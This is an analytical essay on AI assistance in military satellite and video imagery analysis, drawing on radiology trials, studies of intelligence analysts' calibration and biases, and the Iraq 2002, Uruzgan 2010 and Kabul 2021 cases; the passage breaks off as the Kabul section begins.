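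The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for less in its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain*, where it accepts AI that supports human decisions but not AI that impairs or replaces them. Any rule that applies only to targeting will be hard to enforce on imagery reports, since an analyst may describe the clearing for a policymaker and a targeting team may later use the same description.

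### Two readers and the errors they share

There is also a statistical argument for separation. A second reader is useful only if that reader catches things the first one misses. Say that a set of images contains 100 launchers, and that an analyst and a model search it separately and each miss 20. If their misses are independent, the model also misses 20% of the analyst's 20, so only 4 launchers escape both. If they miss the same 20, the second search adds nothing. In general,

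$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. With both rates at 20%, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 12 launchers unfound.

Training a model to agree with analysts raises that correlation. It might cut the model's own misses from 20 launchers to 15, but the analyst might also miss 12 of those 15. The pair would then miss 12 launchers instead of 4, even though the model had improved. A weaker model that missed 30 launchers, independently of the analyst, would leave the pair missing only 6, but a developer who compared the models on their own would reject it.

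The model's errors cannot be fully independent of the analyst's, because thick cloud hides a vehicle from both. Limiting the model to detection doesn't guarantee independence either, since detectors learn from labels that people draw. If labellers routinely overlook launchers under one kind of net, the detector learns to treat them as background. Labels from staged exercises would avoid this particular shared error.

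Independence also produces more false alarms when the agency follows up everything that either reader flags. If each reader wrongly flags 10 of 100 empty clearings, the agency investigates an average of 19 empty clearings when the readers' mistakes are independent, and 10 when their mistakes are identical.

These calculations assume that both readers search every image, which is the work Pierson wants to save. If analysts check only the spots the machine flags, the pair finds a launcher only when the machine flags it and the analyst confirms it. With independent miss rates of 20%, they find 64 of the 100 launchers. A pair that missed the same launchers would find 80, so independence makes the result worse here. The real result would probably be better than 64, since confirming a launcher in a marked spot is easier than finding it in a whole scene. Machine-first detection does not give analysts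 a second reader, but it is a reasonable way to stretch too few of them, because often nobody would otherwise look at the image at all.

### Where seeing ends

Pierson includes launchers among the objects that machines should track, but the dispute in the clearing is over whether the object is a launcher. More useful labels usually contain more interpretation. A developer could restrict the detector to "long vehicle", which anyone can check by measuring, but analysts would get alerts for lorry parks across the region.

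Change detection has the same difficulty. According to Bordoloi, NGA wants tools that identify "meaningful changes". A model that ignores snow, shadows and harvested fields but reports new vehicles has learned somebody's view of which changes matter.

A detector might give each of six vehicles in a clearing a score of 0.6 for being a launcher. If the analyst's screen shows only detections above 0.7, it will mark none of them, but if it shows detections above 0.5, it will mark all six. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one launcher. *Testing the Limits* (2026), on the law blog Opinio Juris, warns that turning complex assessments into thresholds and predictions can narrow commanders' judgement and steer them towards the machine's choices.

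The choice of what to flag also affects what people never see. Captions in Pierson's paper present not having to scan entire scenes or review every image as an advantage for analysts. But if nobody checks the unflagged imagery, nobody will find what the detector missed. Searching a random sample of it by hand would give an estimate of the number of misses, and would be a good use of the exception Pierson allows for manual scanning.

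Officials disagree about how much of the work machines should do. Kalweit also wanted machines to suggest hypotheses, "providing alternatives of what this activity might be", according to Air University. NGA already buys some interpretation from outside the agency. ExecutiveGov describes the agency's $500 million Luno programme as acquiring finished products, including activity analysis, instead of raw imagery.

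A blurred boundary can still be useful if the test is whether a colleague could check the claim against the image. "Six vehicles, each about 12 metres long" passes this test. "Launchers" passes only when the distinguishing features are visible and not, for instance, covered by netting, while "have deployed" can't be checked against any single image. The wording a model may use would therefore depend on the image, and a vision-language model could in principle adjust its wording more easily than a detector with a short, fixed list of classes.

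### The Swedish screening trial

Pierson points to radiology as a parallel, in which machines make the first pass and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. The MASAI trial, in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested a version of this on almost 106,000 women. Ordinarily, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software first scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that low- and intermediate-risk cases then went to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two. About 90% of cases went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

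*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The detection rates in the first row below come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

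| Measure | AI group | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers, 82 against 93, could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The higher share of cancers caught mostly reflects extra cancers found at screening, some of which might not otherwise have come to light before the next round.

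This is good evidence that software can direct experts' attention safely. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI only determined how many radiologists read each one. To do the same, NGA would need an analyst to look at each image and a second to look at the suspicious ones, and it doesn't have enough analysts for that.

MASAI did not test independent readers either, since radiologists could see the software's marks. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. The meeting also gave the programme a way to deal with the AI's extra false alarms.

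### Radiologists who could see the AI's estimate

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how seeing a machine's estimate affects an expert's judgement. In the study, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 patients. They worked with and without an AI's probability for each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray.

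The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4%. A statistical combination of the AI's estimate and the radiologist's own would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so each contained information that the other lacked.

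To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model that works in log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} + b\,E$$

Here $q$ is the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's estimate, $p$ is the probability afterwards, and $E$ is the evidence that the AI adds. For a perfect reasoner, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and $E$ leaves out whatever the radiologist has already taken into account. The radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight ($d = 0.88$) but gave the AI's evidence far too little ($b = 0.26$). They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

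An analyst who starts at even odds that the vehicles in the clearing are launchers might move to 65% because of their length. A model might also report 65% for the same reason. If the analyst treated the two estimates as independent and gave both full weight, the combined estimate would rise to 78% without any new evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's estimate to calculate who should handle each case. Most cases were best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when a missed condition was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI's estimate. This supports dividing the work by how clear the case is rather than by whether the task is seeing or judging. For imagery, it suggests letting the model handle obvious cases and having analysts record their own view of doubtful ones before they see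 the model's.

The clinical history result favours analysts, who may likewise know things the model doesn't, such as which unit has its barracks near the clearing. However, this advantage lasts only while the model lacks the same information. Agarwal and colleagues' AI had no clinical histories to learn from, because privacy rules and logistics make them hard to obtain for training. An agency could give its unit records to a model if classification rules allowed.

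### How far the comparison with radiology goes

Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most of the conditions, so they measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists. They also leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI. A vision-language model might be easier to use well than a model that gives only a probability, because an analyst can check a sentence such as "the axle spacing matches a transporter" against the image. But it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

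Mammograms are standard views of the same part of the body, whereas satellite images vary with sensor, angle, season and terrain. Military forces can also hide equipment under netting or build decoys, and cancer screening doesn't face deliberate deception of this kind. Doctors eventually learn of most missed cancers that go on to cause symptoms, so a trial can count them, but an agency may never learn about a launcher that nobody noticed.

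The medical evidence also mainly concerns the part of the work that Pierson would give to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, separates perceptual tasks from open-ended reasoning and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in two perceptual tasks, breast screening and colonoscopy. Nobody in MASAI or in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments had to work out what an opponent intended. Leaving that judgement to analysts makes sense only if they are good at it.

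## What experiments show about analysts' judgement

Most psychological experiments on intelligence analysts' judgement have not used images, and none of the studies below did. In them, people made political forecasts, answered surveys or solved written problems. The results still matter for the netted vehicles, because anyone who trains a model on analysts' choices, or leaves the hard judgements to analysts, assumes that analysts are usually right and know roughly how sure to be.

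Much of this research follows from Richards Heuer's claim, in a book on the psychology of intelligence analysis (CIA, 1999), that cognitive biases are consistent, predictable errors caused by mental shortcuts. He compared them to optical illusions, which still fool people who know about them. If most analysts make the same error, a majority vote will not remove it. Heuer's evidence came largely from people in other professions, such as doctors and stock market analysts. He believed it would apply to intelligence analysts too, and repeated some of the simpler experiments with military officers.

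### Fifteen Canadian analysts

The best evidence in analysts' favour comes from a Canadian government unit that assessed events in the Middle East and Africa. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 of the unit's analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit later determined whether the forecast events had happened.

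The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. Mandel and Barnes split that score into three parts:

$$\bar{B} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) - D + C = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the share of forecast events that happened. Someone who gave every event this probability would score 0.240. $D$ is discrimination, or how well the analysts separated events that happened from those that did not, and $C$ is the calibration error. Discrimination accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in an earlier study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

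The remaining error came mainly from underconfidence. Stated probabilities differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points, usually because the analysts had been too cautious. They were most cautious about harder questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. But they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply hedging.

A consistent error of this kind is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes used a formula that moves each forecast $f$ away from 50%:

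$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

The best value of $a$ for these analysts was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 65% into 80%. This cut the typical gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A model that learned to copy the analysts' probabilities would also be too cautious, but its developer could apply the same correction. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before applying it, because it would make an overconfident group's forecasts worse.

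In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) questioned how far the result generalises. Almost all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, so many of the questions may have been easy. Experts rated the questions' difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could have affected their ratings. Tetlock and Mellers also point out that the Brier score penalises a missed war and a false alarm equally, although policymakers don't consider them equally bad.

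The study also left out some of the judgements most relevant to imagery. Mandel and Barnes did not score explanations, such as the probable cause of an event, which made up a quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the unit's reports. An analyst makes this kind of judgement when explaining why six vehicles are under a net.

### Nearly 2,000 overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite error in a much larger group. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023, while they were studying at defence and intelligence colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

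When participants gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys were about equally overconfident.

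Participants who expressed more certainty tended to be less accurate. If this holds for analysts, a rater who prefers decisive reports will often reward the less accurate analyst.

The officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were shown. For example, Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and asked others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they came to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of 280 questions. An analyst might therefore give launchers a higher probability when asked "Are these launchers?" than when asked to divide 100% between launchers, transporters and decoys. For this reason, Friedman recommends considering several hypotheses at once.

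### Why both results can be true

The two studies measured different things:

| | Canadian forecasts | Friedman's surveys |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 regional specialists in one unit | 1,894 officials from across defence and government |
| Task | Forecasts in the analysts' own reports | Set statements, mostly about current facts |
| Review | Consultation with colleagues and a manager's approval | None |
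| Pressure | Answerable to managers and senior readers | Private feedback on their biases |
| Usual error | Too little certainty | Too much certainty |

An analyst writing a report can avoid a question that the evidence doesn't answer, but someone answering a survey has to give a figure. Friedman says his results measure intuition, which is only one part of an official judgement. Mandel and Barnes describe theirs as the product of an organisation, because a manager had reviewed each forecast and other experts had often commented on it.

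*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts by US analysts. According to Friedman, the forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

The same analysts can be underconfident on one kind of question and overconfident on another in one sitting. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities. The analysts answered true-or-false questions comparing two cities and said how confident they were in each answer. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Averaged over tests before and after a training course, their confidence on the true-or-false questions was 12 percentage points lower than their accuracy,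 but their ranges contained the right figure only about 56% of the time.

Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence throughout, because nobody would hold the analysts to account for a wrong answer about a city. The analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions, which suggests that fear of blame does not fully explain analysts' caution. The difficulty and form of a question probably matter too. An analyst looking at the vehicle in the clearing could be too hesitant to call it a launcher and too sure of the range they estimate for its length.

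For preference training, the evidence gives more support to learning from approved reports than from quick choices between drafts, although none of these studies compared the two directly. An analyst who picks one of two drafts in a minute, with no colleague to object, is working in conditions more like those of Friedman's surveys, while a report that has gone through a manager is closer to the Canadian forecasts.

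### What framing effects imply

A framing effect occurs when the wording of the same options changes which one people choose. In a standard problem, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. The first saves 200 people for certain, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. Most people choose the first programme when they read that it will save 200 people, but the second when they read that 400 people will die under the first.

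Valerie Reyna and three colleagues gave 30 framing problems to 36 intelligence agents, 63 students and 54 other college-educated adults (*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, 2014; group sizes from Jarrett, 2013, *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*). The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults fell in between. The agents were volunteers from one US federal agency, where they had worked for an average of seven years (Association for Psychological Science, *Spooky Judgments*).

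The study's sample does not represent imagery analysts well. About 77% of the agents were special agents, and another 16% were administrative staff. They also chose between gambles in which other people's lives were at stake, so the study measured attitudes to risk rather than accuracy about facts.

*When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (Reyna, 2018) argues that experienced people show a larger framing effect because they rely more on the gist of a problem. They see a choice between saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, and give less weight to the exact numbers. The same habit can help an expert see what matters in a mass of detail, and Reyna links it to healthier decisions elsewhere. A large framing effect in the laboratory therefore doesn't show that agents do their daily work badly, or that students would do it better.

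The evidence suggests that experience does not protect raters from being influenced by wording. One draft could say that some vehicles have "a 65% chance of being launchers" and another that they have "a 35% chance of being something else". These mean the same thing, but an experienced rater might consistently choose one. A developer could check for this by showing raters both versions.

### Training people to be less sure

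Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read this (lower is better). That is a useful gain from such a short exercise, but their average was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% throughout. About 91% of the improvement came from expressing less certainty.

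Expressing less certainty helps only people who are too certain. The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes and feedback. It taught analysts to check their confidence by imagining a choice between winning $1,000 if their answer was right and spinning a wheel that paid out with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who has said 80% and would rather spin the wheel should lower the figure. The course also had analysts assume that their answer was wrong and think of reasons why.

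After the course, the analysts' 90% ranges contained the right figure more often, but the analysts became even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident, rather than better at telling when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

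This supports a complaint by Mandel and Tetlock that agencies try to reduce bias without first finding out its direction. They add that agencies almost entirely ignore noise, the inconsistency that makes an analyst judge similar evidence differently on different days. If a developer sent raters on such a course, the raters might choose more reports that say 65% instead of 90%, but the developer would still have to find out whether 65% was more accurate.

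### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations, and picks the one with the least evidence against it. Official US and British handbooks include the technique.

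Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and had to use it in the task. All 50 had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him, such as the languages he spoke. They knew how common each fact was in each tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up. The researchers could calculate the right answer from these figures, and it was a tribe with a 46% probability.

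| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

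The totals differ because some analysts did not write down enough for the researchers to judge.

ACH made the analysts' work look more thorough without making their answers more accurate. Both groups were right only slightly more often than the one time in four expected from guessing. A supervisor grading their work against ICD 203 would probably give the ACH group more credit for testing its assumptions.

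One weakness of ACH is that it has no step for considering how common each explanation is to begin with. Suppose that vehicles under nets in a region are four times as likely to be transporters as launchers. An analyst notices a spacing that is twice as common among launchers as among transporters. The odds of a launcher rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. An analyst who only asks which explanation the spacing contradicts could easily pick launchers.

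The experiment is an imperfect test of the method as Heuer designed it, because only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe. Most also counted the evidence in favour, as most of the untrained group did. Dhami and colleagues consider this departure sensible because the rule discards relevant information. The departure also suggests that confirmation bias was less of a problem among these analysts than the technique assumes. However, the analysts had a well-defined problem with reliable facts, and might do worse on an ambiguous one.

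### Words or numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant odds of about 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging.

Intelligence organisations still tend to express uncertainty in words such as "likely" instead of numbers, as Irwin and Mandel (2022) note in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, a study of how experts and non-experts interpret the two formats and which they prefer. In the 1960s, Sherman Kent, often called the father of modern intelligence analysis, lamented analysts' reluctance to be explicit about uncertainty, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that this reluctance largely persists. Even the Canadian unit, whose analysts put numbers on their forecasts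 for internal use, left the numbers out of its finished reports.

Readers don't reliably understand what probability an analyst means by a word such as "likely". Agencies try to fix this with official scales, like the one in ICD 203, that assign each term a numerical range. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed an experiment on such scales, using a fairer measure of agreement than the original analysis had used. They still concluded that agencies' current methods do not get writers and readers to attach the same meaning to a phrase.

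Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales of probability phrases from the meanings people already give to each phrase. Readers understood these scales better than the official US and British intelligence scales. An agency that insists on words rather than numbers could adopt a scale of this kind.

Using words instead of percentages doesn't improve judgement either. Friedman had some officials answer with phrases, and they were overconfident in much the same way. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Vague words also make such errors harder to find. Mandel and Barnes had to leave about 16% of the Canadian forecasts out of their main analysis because terms such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise to score.

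A preference pair about the clearing might contain "likely launchers" and "65% likely to be launchers". If raters choose the first because they are used to that wording, the model will learn to leave out the number. A commander could then misread "likely", and developers would lack the number they need to check the model's calibration.

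## How analysts have misread imagery and video

The experiments on analysts' judgement used written questions, so they don't cover the first mistake an imagery analyst can make, failing to see what is in the picture. Most of the evidence on missed details comes from laboratory studies and radiology. Official inquiries are more informative about how analysts misinterpret what they do see, and three of them concern satellite images or full-motion video.

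### Missing what is in the picture

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures designed to resemble X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

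Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose an analyst notices a dark shape under some trees, and a share $p$ of similar images contain a launcher. Reporting a launcher is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{launcher})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{no launcher})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $c_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. If the costs are equal and half the images contain launchers, any evidence in favour of a launcher is enough. If one image in 100 contains one, the shape must be 99 times as likely with a launcher as without. A missed launcher may well be 99 times as costly as a false alarm, which would cancel this out, but people's habits can follow how often they find something rather than what a miss would cost.

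A rater who overlooks a launcher will prefer "no military vehicles visible" to a draft that correctly reports one, and the preference pair will not show the mistake. People who hand-check imagery that a detector hasn't flagged would also be especially likely to miss launchers, because that sample would contain hardly any.

In a related error, called satisfaction of search, people who have found one target miss another. An analyst might report six vehicles under netting and overlook a seventh at the tree line. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists found that they often keep looking after finding one abnormality and still miss the second, although the name suggests that they are satisfied and stop.

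Professional experience changes how people search. In 2015 Laura Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, asked radar imagery analysts, radar engineers and novices to find targets in pairs of radar images. The analysts' results differed markedly from those of both other groups. This is one of the few published studies of working imagery analysts, but it compared levels of expertise and did not measure how often analysts err in ordinary work.

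Intelligence agencies do not appear to publish figures on how often their imagery analysts disagree about the same image. Such a figure would need careful reading in any case. Say that two analysts search 100 clearings and each reports launchers in five, but they agree on only one of those five. They also agree that 91 clearings are empty, so their overall agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

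$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The two analysts agree on almost all the empty ground but on hardly any of the launchers.

Inquiries into particular failures describe analysts' reasoning in far more detail, but they can't provide an error rate either. Officials usually open them after a war or disaster, so correct calls and undiscovered mistakes go unexamined. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, described the Kabul strike of 2021 as "unique" among thousands, according to The Intercept (2021). To know whether he was right, somebody would have to review a random sample of the other strikes just as closely.

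### Tanker trucks in Iraq, 2002

The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons. That claim rested mainly on satellite images, according to the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005).

The images showed trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots from March 2002. At about 11 sites, imagery analysts noticed signs that some trucks might be moving chemical munitions. The most important was a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had regularly accompanied Iraq's chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts also saw unusual security and, at one or more sites, freshly levelled topsoil, which they took as a sign of concealment.

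Specialists in chemical weapons then drew three conclusions, each based on the one before. They concluded that the tankers indicated chemical munitions, that the number of shipments meant Iraqi forces already had these munitions, and that Iraq must therefore have restarted production within the past year. The imagery showed only the trucks, the guards and the soil. If each conclusion had been 80% likely given the previous one, the last would have been about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The commission criticised the analysts for failing to carry the uncertainty forward in this way, which made the final judgement look much firmer than it was.

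The first conclusion was also weaker than it seemed. Tankers had accompanied chemical shipments, but they can also supply water or fight fires, which any ammunition depot might need. Suppose that 5 of every 100 shipments are chemical, and that tankers accompany all of those and one in five of the ordinary ones. Tankers would then accompany 5 chemical shipments and 19 ordinary ones, so only 21% of the shipments with tankers would be chemical. The commission thought analysts should have considered water supply, firefighting and conventional munitions as alternatives.

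The apparent rise in activity may also have come from more frequent imaging. The United States more than doubled its imagery collection on Iraq's suspected weapons programmes in 2001 and 2002, and expanded it over Baghdad and suspect sites in March 2002, when analysts began to see new shipments. If a tanker visits a depot one day in five, 10 days of images will show it about twice and 25 days of images about five times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Satellites had not regularly photographed the Al Musayyib Barracks, one of the key sites, before that March, so analysts had no baseline. Not all of them knew that collection had changed. The commission could not say how much of the apparent increase this explained, but it thought the change in collection probably contributed to the mistake.

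Other sources seemed to support the images, but analysts rated none of the human reports of renewed production as highly reliable. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons came from confidence about biological weapons, which in turn came largely from Curveball, a source who had made his story up. The two judgements appeared to support each other, but both relied partly on his account.

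After the war, inspectors visited the two sites with the strongest signs of chemical weapons and found no such weapons. NGA used interviews with Al Musayyib's former commanders to re-examine its images of the site, and concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and logistics.

Suppose a developer had collected preference pairs in October 2002 by asking analysts to choose between two drafts for an image of Al Musayyib, "Samarra-type tanker indicates movement of chemical munitions" and "Tanker at an ammunition depot, purpose unknown." Most of the analysts involved would probably have chosen the first, and a model trained on many such choices would have learned to treat a tanker as evidence of chemical weapons. Asking more analysts would not have helped much, because they shared the error. A choice between "activity has increased" and "activity is unchanged" would have been even less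 reliable, because an image does not show how often a satellite passed over the site before. The developer could have added the site's imaging history to the prompt, but only after realising that it mattered.

### Children in the video, Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Predator drone was following vehicles through the mountains near the Afghan province of Uruzgan. American special forces and Afghan troops were a few miles away in the village of Khod, and intercepted radio messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) made public the official transcript, which shows that Americans in several places watched the vehicles for more than four hours.

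The drone's crew sat in Nevada. In Florida, analysts known as screeners watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew decided what to radio to an air controller in Khod, who advised the ground commander but could not see the video. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, follows these messages through Major General Timothy McHale's Army investigation.

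| Local time | What the screeners reported | What the crew told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pick-up | A possible rifle |
| 05:36 | At least one child near the other vehicle | Nothing yet |
| 05:38 | Two children at that vehicle | Two possible children |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving the area and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing of this assessment |
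| 07:38 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The crew immediately disputed the first reports of children. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot later told McHale that the crew added "possible" whenever it was unsure of a screener's report. At 07:38 the controller asked whether "children" meant toddlers or teenagers, in an exchange that Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) also quotes. The crew answered without first asking the screeners, who then agreed and later revised their own count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

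By then the crew was reading almost everything as a sign of an attack. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator said that this was what the Taliban did. When the crew saw no rifles, it assumed the men had left them in the vehicles. After American jets flew overhead, the vehicles turned west, away from the troops, and the crew and the controller wondered whether they were circling round to attack from the side. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, and he answered that it could have travelled north. Both driving towards the village and turning away from it had counted as threats. If people would interpret evidence the same way whatever it showed, it can't help them tell a convoy of fighters from a convoy of families.

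The pilot defended his reports as the safest course for the troops on the ground. That is partly a judgement about priorities, and a commander might have shared it. But nobody passed on the screeners' assessment, which the commander needed to weigh the risk to the troops against the risk to the passengers.

Helicopters soon fired on the vehicles. Their crews knew of at least three weapons and 21 men of military age but had not been told of any adolescents or children, according to a book passage reproduced in Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists students, shopkeepers, and men and women on their way to medical appointments among them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.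 report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports McHale's finding that the drone crew had led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents.

What a model learned from a preference pair from that morning would have depended on who made the choice. At 05:38 the screeners would presumably have preferred "two children", and the drone crew "two possible children" or no mention of them. If a developer had collected edits instead, the screeners' message would have been the rejected draft and the crew's radio message would have been the preferred version. Someone grading the two against ICD 203 might also have favoured "possible" because it expresses uncertainty, but the text alone would not have shown that the uncertainty came from people who expected to see fighters. The model would not have learned from either group's choices that there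 were women in the vehicles, because the screeners had reported none and the crew repeated that report.

### Eight hours in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber from the Afghan branch of Islamic State killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Over the next few days US forces received more than 60 reports of further threats, some contradictory, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). On 29 August, as many as six drones were watching a compound that intelligence had linked to the group. At 08:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and the drones followed it for eight hours. At 16:53, after it had parked in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, a drone fired a missile at it.

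The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of Said's classified review. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of an earlier military investigation that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. Those pages record the analysts' reasons. Most of the last column below comes from the newspaper's own reporting from Kabul.

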